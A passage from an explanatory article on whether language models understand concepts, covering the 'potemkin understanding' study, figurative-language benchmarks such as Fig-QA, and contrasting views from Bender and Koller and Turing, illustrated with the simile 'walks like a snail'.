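if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

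Any person who answers the keystone questions in S correctly therefore understands the concept. Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If F_l contains an interpretation that gives the right answer to every question in S but wrong answers to others, a model can pass without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

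They conclude that human tests are valid for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models misunderstand in the same ways as people. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. The tests would still be valid if models made mistakes that people don't, as long as none of those misinterpretations let a model pass the keystone questions.

To find out whether potemkins occur in practice, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got about 27% of the recognition answers wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case GPT-4o correctly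 explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme as required, and then correctly said that they didn't.

The researchers also had models produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and asked them separately whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, in under 2%. Consistency did not guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

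The study's biggest weakness is that it had no human comparison group. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. If that's right, the definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that it predicted later success only slightly better. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the failure rates are out of date, but the argument about what makes a test valid doesn't depend on those rates.

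The evidence is mixed on whether models make the same mistakes as people with figurative language. The fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie shared no more mistakes with people on Fig-QA than expected by chance, but GPT-4 repaired the same reversed metaphors as the students did.

### Three views of one simile

A model might read "The old lady walks like a snail" and write "She walks very slowly." Whether that shows understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means.

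Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that meaning links the form of language to something outside it, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only form, so in their view a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. The imitation works until a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't help. Liu and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to expect that figurative language, which relies on physical and social knowledge, will be hard for models trained only on text.

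Others hold that the right behaviour, if broad and consistent enough, is all anyone can ask for. In an example from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an examiner asks a machine whether a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day could just as well use a winter's day. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, it says that the phrase means a typical one. Turing thought that people wouldn't dismiss such answers as a simple trick if the machine kept them up at length.

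Mancoridis and colleagues' view of understanding is closer to Turing's than their title suggests. By their definition, a model has a concept if its answers match f* on every relevant text, whatever goes on inside it. Their only disagreement with someone who trusts a high score is about how much a small sample of answers proves.

| View | What "She walks very slowly" shows | What would count for more |
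|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Nothing about understanding, if the model learned only from text | Training that connects "walk" and "slow" to things outside text |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Little, until it is clear that a model with a wrong reading wouldn't write the same | Correct answers where a model's misreading would show, such as whether she leaves a wet trail |
| Broad, consistent behaviour | A little, as one correct answer among many needed | Long questioning about this simile and others, without contradictions |

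The follow-up questions matter because a model could write "She walks very slowly" from memory of the phrase "at a snail's pace". A person who gives that answer will also expect her to take longer to cross a road, and will know that "The soap feels like a snail" has nothing to do with speed. GPT-3 would have failed a consistency test, since its four explanations contradicted one another for more than a third of the Fig-QA sentences. GPT-4 does much better, but Ichien and colleagues still warn that its interpretations don't establish that it thinks as people do.

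A test score can't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because the argument concerns where a model's words get their meaning. But it assumes a model trained only on text, and the leading models no longer fit that description. Ichien and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text and adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. It is harder to say whether this supplies the missing connection between the word "snail" and the animal, since a photograph shows that a snail is small and shiny but not that it is slow. *Can GPT replace human raters?* attributes the models' weaker results on physical metaphors to a lack of perceptual experience, which would support Bender and Koller. But the same study found that the models did well on metaphors about motion, and "walks like a snail" is a comparison about motion.
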